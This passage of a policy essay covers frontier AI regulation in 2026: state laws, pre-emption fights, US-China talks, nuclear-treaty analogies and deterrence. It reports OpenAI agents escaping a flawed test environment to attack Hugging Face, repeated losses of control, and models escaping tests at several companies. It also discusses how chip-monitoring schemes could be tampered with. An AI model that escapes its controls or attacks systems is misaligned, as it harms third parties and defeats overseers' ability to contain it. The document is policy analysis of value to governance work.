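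Most of the recent opponents of state laws give more weight to the harm to American companies. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote in March 2026 that fifty different state regimes would "threaten to stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a "patchwork" of laws would threaten America's global competitiveness. Joel Kaplan of Meta said the EU's code would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

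These two arguments need different answers. Ackman's, about enemies who ignore the rule, is a strong argument against a pause. If American companies stopped training for six months and Chinese companies didn't, the Chinese companies would probably catch up by several months. But SB 53 doesn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model. A company can publish its framework and transparency report the day it releases a model, so a Chinese rival gains hardly any time.

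The cost argument concerns rivals with fewer rules to follow, so its strength depends on how much the rules cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, 131 of which were enacted in 2025, so it is weak evidence of what three laws on frontier developers cost.

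A patchwork of state laws burdens companies that have to follow fifty definitions of the same thing. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, says that inconsistent rules are hardest on smaller businesses. The state frontier laws mostly avoid this problem because they exempt anyone who trains models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, put most duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and use nearly the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that all three states have adopted.

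Supporters of regulation also answer Ackman by pointing out that GTG-1002 and a Russian espionage group both used Claude, which is made by a company subject to American law. This is a good reply to the claim that rules on domestic companies can't affect foreign states. It is weaker evidence for SB 53, because Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts in September 2025, more than three months before the law took effect. The law would matter more for companies that are less willing to look for misuse than those that have reported it voluntarily.

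Another reply to Sacks is that a law that makes developers guard their weights helps to keep the lead he worries about losing, because a hostile state that steals a frontier model gains years of American work without paying for it. The existing American laws do this only weakly. A large developer has to describe how it protects unreleased weights, but the protection doesn't have to be good enough to stop criminals, let alone a state. The EU requires "adequate" security, and its code calls for companies to plan for outside thieves and insiders. A requirement to reach one of RAND's higher security levels would do more for both safety and competitiveness, though it would also cost more.

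The last reply is that governments can make defenders prepare, even when the law can't reach the attacker or the attacker's model. This is the strongest of the three replies, but it means Ackman is partly right. If the best protection against a lawless state is a well-defended bank, AI law is only part of the answer and perhaps not the most important part.

### The White House accord and the fight over pre-emption

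The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and nobody can sue a company for breaking it. The text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point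 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

The outside evaluation goes further than SB 53, which only requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators. The accord might also gain some legal force indirectly, because a state could use ordinary consumer law to accuse a company of misleading customers if it claims to keep these promises and doesn't. Like SB 53, though, the accord focuses more on models that misbehave than on people who misuse them. Companies promise to make sure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but an attack that a customer intends is a different problem.

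The administration has also tried to stop states from writing their own rules. Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), but this normally requires Congress to pass a statute or an agency to act under one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband funding from some states.

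In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard. Its framework said that states should not regulate AI development or punish developers for a third party's unlawful use of their products. The criminal in the bank example is such a third party. Under this rule, a state could still prosecute him if it caught him, but it could not fine the company whose model he used.

The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would stop states from adding new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a floor, replacing only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If Congress set a 72-hour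 deadline for reporting incidents, for example, California's 15-day deadline would no longer apply, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a federal minimum standard more likely than a ban on state laws, although Trump could veto either. At the start of December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI.

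### What enforcement there has been

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, but not under the state's frontier AI law. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over these attacks. Bonta's office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

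California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and endangered the public. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

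SB 53's wording may partly explain why Bonta used older laws. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and there is no public sign of a loss near $1 billion. OpenAI might still have had to report the incident if its agents deceived the company to escape its controls, but the state would have to argue over several untested phrases in SB 53 to prove it. The older laws let the state argue about misleading statements and public danger, concepts judges know well.

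The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. That would be only $200,000 per defendant if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each misled customer and there were a million of them. The state's request for an order making OpenAI test its models safely may matter more, because such an order could prevent another escape and a $200,000 fine probably wouldn't.

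Even if California won its suit completely, the result would reveal little about hostile states, because no outsider was misusing OpenAI's model. But Bonta has claimed that developers have a wider duty than the one the suit relies on. When he subpoenaed the company, he said developers must make sure their models do not "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A duty not to enable attacks would cover those by a criminal who supervises AI agents, and the White House wants to forbid this kind of liability.

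SB 53 is also hard to enforce because the state has to find out about violations. Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 support this criticism. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Illinois's audits are meant to help, but they are more than a year away.

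The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, and there appears to be no public record of a fine since. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force at the beginning of December.

Nobody has shown that any of these laws has reduced misuse. California's first public summary of critical safety incidents is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The summaries will leave out names and details and cover only incidents that meet the laws' narrow definitions. A rise in the numbers could mean that companies had more incidents or only that they reported more of them. To determine whether the laws reduce misuse, researchers would need to know how many attackers each company stopped, how many of those moved to another model, and how many then succeeded. None of the laws requires a developer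 to publish the first figure, and no developer can know the other two.

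## The US-China talks of 2026 and the example of the nuclear treaty

California's power to fine companies doesn't let it bind a foreign government. A rule on how the Chinese or North Korean state uses AI needs that state's consent and a way for other countries to check that it complies. The United States and China, whose companies make nearly all of the strongest models, raised the subject at presidential meetings in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. So far they have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about accidents. People who want a firmer agreement often point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

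### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments began with little trust. When American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway systems as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos.

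The September result is the best documented, because both governments confirmed it. The White House said in a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), that the two countries had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and would establish a channel for reporting incidents. China's foreign ministry announced the same two steps, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but said of the new name "super intelligence" only that it "respects the US side's wording".

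An incident channel would help most when one country's AI accidentally does damage in the other. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, Washington could have told Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to find that its own agents were probably responsible. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

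The White House announced the dialogue in September, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a speech in New York on 10 November. Some outlets reported the speech as the dialogue's launch, including Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

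Much less is on record about the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes the phrase without saying who used it. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

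The agreement on military decisions depends on Bessent's word, because it appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. In a television interview that AsiaOne quotes, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second rule would allow a general to order an offensive and leave a thousand drones to pick their own targets, which the first would forbid.

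Xi publicly called for the two countries to keep AI always under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. Caution is also warranted because the White House said in May that Trump and Xi had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements did not affirm it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

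At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which he called "almost completely good". He could hold that view and still want guardrails with China, since a deal between two countries is not global regulation. But such a deal would leave out North Korea, Iran and Russia. Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and he, Trump and Xi agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

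### Whether they discussed attacks by third parties

American officials raised misuse by criminals and terrorists more than once. In May Bessent said the two delegations would set up a protocol to keep "non-state" actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On 21 September he again said he hoped the two sides could agree on dangers that included non-state actors, and he also named uncontrollable agents, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports that the Americans also wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks.

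China's public statements are less specific. In its account of the September talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). He could have meant misuse by criminals or by the American armed forces.

So the subject was on the American agenda, and China seems willing to discuss some version of it. The protocol that Bessent promised in May has not appeared in public. Unofficial talks have made more progress. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have been meeting since 2019, and that their talks led to a Brookings report this year on AI risks from non-state actors.

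The two governments share an interest in stopping AI-enabled attacks, since a criminal with a good open-weight model can rob a Chinese bank as easily as an American one. That interest is weaker when one government benefits from the attacker. China, for example, is unlikely to help stop Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft says is aligned with the Chinese state.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

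The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five members as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

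The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare those records with their own measurements, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. They try to detect a missing "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, before a state could turn it into a bomb.

Measurement alone can't do this at a large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. This is one reason for the cameras and seals, which can show that somebody opened a container even when the scales aren't precise enough to show what they took.

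The original system also covered mainly what a country declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a large secret weapons programme alongside the facilities they visited. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol, which lets inspectors go to undeclared places and take samples from surfaces. The protocol is voluntary, though more than 130 countries have accepted it.

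If the inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's 35-member board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. Any of the council's five permanent members, which are also the five countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, can veto either measure.

### How much credit the treaty deserves

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 would have them within a decade. Today nine do. Supporters of the nuclear treaty see this limited spread as its great achievement, and proposals for an AI treaty often start from that example.

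A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval carried in Russian, attributes much of the limited spread of nuclear weapons to causes other than the treaty. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, backed by promises of protection and threats to withdraw it. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, while Argentina and Brazil abandoned their programmes after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them as apartheid ended. The countries that were determined to have the bomb and could withstand the pressure got it.

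I think that is mostly right about causes but slightly understates the treaty's effect, because pressure works better when inspectors can prove what a country is doing. The treaty also gave governments with doubts about the bomb a respectable reason to go without it, and some assurance that their neighbours were doing the same. Of the roughly 190 countries that have joined, only North Korea has gone on to build a nuclear weapon.

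### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors that it never received. It did not let inspectors in until 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it declared.

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it thought North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. A member may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and nobody else has to agree. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in exchange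 for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier.

The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003. The council imposed no penalty, partly because China opposed sanctions. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006 and had tested five more by September 2017. The council imposed sanctions after the first test, but by then it was too late to prevent North Korea from building a weapon.

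The inspectors caught a false declaration within months of arriving, more than a decade before the first test, but governments could not agree on how to respond to the evidence. An AI agreement with perfect inspections would have the same problem if an ally of the violator could veto a response.

A country that left an AI agreement would keep its chips, its engineers and its copies of any model, much as North Korea kept its reactor and fuel. But unlike plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years, AI chips wear out or fall behind within several years, and few countries can make good replacements. Suppliers could therefore hurt a country that left, if they were all willing to stop selling to it.

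### Counting plutonium, chips and copies

Nuclear inspectors can check whether any plutonium is missing, and chips can be checked the same way. But copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so inspectors can't detect the theft by counting files.

| What inspectors would look for | What makes it possible to find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Few plants make it; missing material leaves a gap in the records | Losses smaller than the measurement error; secret plants |
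| Advanced AI chips | Few factories make them | Smuggled chips and those already sold |
| Large data centres | Heavy use of electricity and cooling | What the chips are computing; small sites |
| Copied model weights | Very little | A copy on a portable drive |

Large data centres are the easiest to find. One with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need roughly 140 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment would show up in satellite images. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would need only about 3 megawatts. An ordinary factory can use that much, so inspectors could easily overlook a cluster that small.

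Inspectors can check the chips at a declared site without seeing all of them. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly moves 10,000 elsewhere. If inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the country moved only 2,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 1,500 to have the same chance. But sampling from a declared list can't find chips that were never on it, such as smuggled ones.

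A limit on the number of chips would also become weaker over time. Physics sets roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. If it halved every year (an invented rate), then three years from now a laboratory limited to 10,000 chips could do what takes 80,000 today. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, each time with the consent of countries that had bought chips under the old one.

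### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an arrangement modelled on the NPT. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, only countries with strong enough AI rules would be able to possess powerful chips. A government that let its rules lapse could lose its chips, whereas a bare promise carries no such penalty. The proposal's weakness is that China is developing its own chips and would have little reason to let the United States judge its laws. Altman and others want an international body that can inspect AI developers as the IAEA inspects reactors.

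Inspectors at a data centre would still need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough training records to prove how it had produced that snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked supply.

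A developer that trained a forbidden model on registered chips would then have to explain snapshots that didn't match its records. But the scheme depends on software inside the chips, and the owner has physical access to them and plenty of time to tamper. The owner may also distrust that software. A Chinese company would probably not want an American chip that records its work for inspectors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in chips it sold there, which Nvidia denied.

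Inspectors might be a security risk. Someone who weighs plutonium at a power station learns little about how to build a warhead, but someone who reads an AI laboratory's training records may learn the methods that put it ahead. Companies would fear commercial spying, and governments would fear spying by other states.

Open-weight models avoid much of this. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that because anyone can download these models, researchers anywhere can test whether they meet an agreed standard. An American institute needs nobody's permission to test DeepSeek's latest model, and CAISI and AISI already run such tests. But they can test a model only after its release, when attackers have it too. An agreement would have to require tests before release and require China to withhold any model that failed.

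China may have more power to do that than the United States does. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. Chinese guidance also names dangers such as models that escape their test environment. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed giving independent evaluators a continuing place inside American AI laboratories, but the Chinese rules don't provide for this. Neither country has suggested letting the other's inspectors into its laboratories.

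### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

The *Foreign Affairs* essay emphasises who owns the technology. Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them closely, while private companies build most advanced AI, under commercial pressure and faster than governments can regulate. AI is also spreading into almost every industry, while nuclear technology has relatively few uses. A tight limit on chips could therefore affect a country's hospitals, banks and software companies, whereas a ban on enriching uranium to weapons grade costs its businesses next to nothing.

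The essay also argues that AI has not had an event comparable to Hiroshima. Models have escaped from tests at several companies, but these incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not caused mass harm, so they create little lasting political pressure for oversight. I find this persuasive as a description of politics, but even a catastrophe might not produce an AI agreement quickly. It took more than twenty years, and the Cuban missile crisis, to get from Hiroshima to the nuclear treaty.

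An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, concludes that AI will be much harder to keep safe, secure and under control than nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense calls this "surety" when it applies to nuclear weapons, and the aim is that nobody can steal one or launch it by mistake. AI companies, by contrast, make money by distributing their product as widely as possible, and OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a test.

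The essay also compares the people in charge of nuclear weapons and AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters chose him, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The head of an AI company who decides to release a dangerous model answers mainly to investors. The essay argues that goodwill is not enough and calls for binding rules for every company involved. This is a good argument for domestic law, but it does not solve the problem of a government that wants the dangerous model for itself.

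People who compare AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, usually want their country to win a race. War on the Rocks notes that Albert Einstein came to regret signing the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about the possibility of a German bomb. Germany never came close to building one. A government that can't inspect its rival's laboratories may race against a programme much weaker than it fears. That is a reason to want some inspection, even if it would catch only large violations.

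### The UN's rules on cyberattacks

States already have rules about attacks on infrastructure, whether or not the attackers use AI. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for state behavior in cyberspace. One norm asks states not to carry out or knowingly support cyberattacks that violate their obligations under international law and deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure. Another asks them not to knowingly let people use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online. The UN General Assembly endorsed the norms without a vote, and all member states reaffirmed them in 2021.

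On 23 December 2015, the day the assembly adopted its resolution, hackers caused the Ukrainian blackout that US prosecutors later blamed on Russian military officers. NotPetya followed in 2017. If France is right about the freezers, Iran broke the same norm in 2026. China's Volt Typhoon is harder to call a breach, because breaking into a power company and waiting there does not damage anything.

The norm against sheltering attackers has had a little more success, when another state applied pressure. After the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, President Biden told Putin that he expected Russia to act against criminals on its territory. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested 14 suspected members of the REvil ransomware gang at the United States' request, and a US official said one of them was behind the pipeline attack. The cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the next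 month.

China and the United States also made a bilateral agreement in September 2015, when Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets. The security company FireEye counted more than 60 break-ins a month by Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. But the decline began about a year before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement probably helped for a while, when the United States was threatening sanctions and China had its own reasons to rein in its hackers.

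The norms' visible record is bound to look bad because nobody can count the attacks they prevented. The norms also give victims a standard to cite when they ask allies for help, as France did. But no inspector checks compliance, and the norms have done little to stop governments that wanted to attack.

### Deterrence without consent

A country that can't get a rival to accept a rule may still be able to deter attacks. It can do this by denial, defending its banks and power stations so well that an attack would probably fail, or by punishment, threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards. Unlike punishment, denial works against any attacker, even one the country can't identify.

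Suppose a government would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 50 if the victim retaliated (the numbers are invented). If it thinks the victim has a 50% chance of identifying it, and would retaliate in 30% of those cases, the chance of punishment is 15% and the expected loss is 7.5, so the attack is worth making. If better investigators raised the chance of identification to 80% and the punishment stayed the same, the expected loss would rise to 12, and a rational government would not attack.

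A missile shows up on radar, so the victim usually knows within minutes where it came from. Tracing a cyberattack takes longer and is less certain. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft after two days, but France took 29 days to blame Iran for the freezer attack. A government that retaliates before it is sure may hit the wrong country, but if it waits for certainty, its allies may lose interest. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, so AI could make attribution harder if attackers from many countries use the same agents and models.

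In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply deterrence to AI development. They expect that if one state seems about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. A rival might start by spying, then corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Knowing this, each state would avoid an all-out bid for dominance.

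They think this already partly describes the situation, and they have a point, because major powers can get into each other's networks and a data centre is a large, fragile building. They recommend that states make their threats clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The plan requires states to recognise a dangerous project in time. A training run for a weapon may look just like one for an office assistant, and a breakthrough in method wouldn't show up in satellite images. During the Cold War, a state could wait until missiles were in the air and still retaliate from its submarines. A state that wants to stop a rival's AI would have to strike before the project succeeds, acting on a guess. The rival might have nuclear weapons and consider the bombing of a data centre an act of war.

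Sabotage may also achieve too little to justify that risk. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet within months. A developer that keeps copies of its partly trained model in several places could resume training once it found other chips. The supporters' best reply is that a delay of a few months might matter a great deal in a close race, and that fear of sabotage could lead both sides to negotiate inspections.

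Attribution is an unusual problem here because a corrupted training run can look like an ordinary software fault. If the developer doesn't realise it was attacked, it will fix the fault and carry on, without learning that a rival wants it to stop. If it wrongly suspects sabotage, it may retaliate for its own mistake. A state that wants its sabotage to deter would therefore have to admit to it, at least privately, and accept the danger of doing so.

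Deterrence by denial is more promising than threats of punishment against both small cults and North Korea. Such threats would do little to deter a small cult, which has no data centre to bomb, and little more to deter North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make a military response to a theft almost unthinkable.
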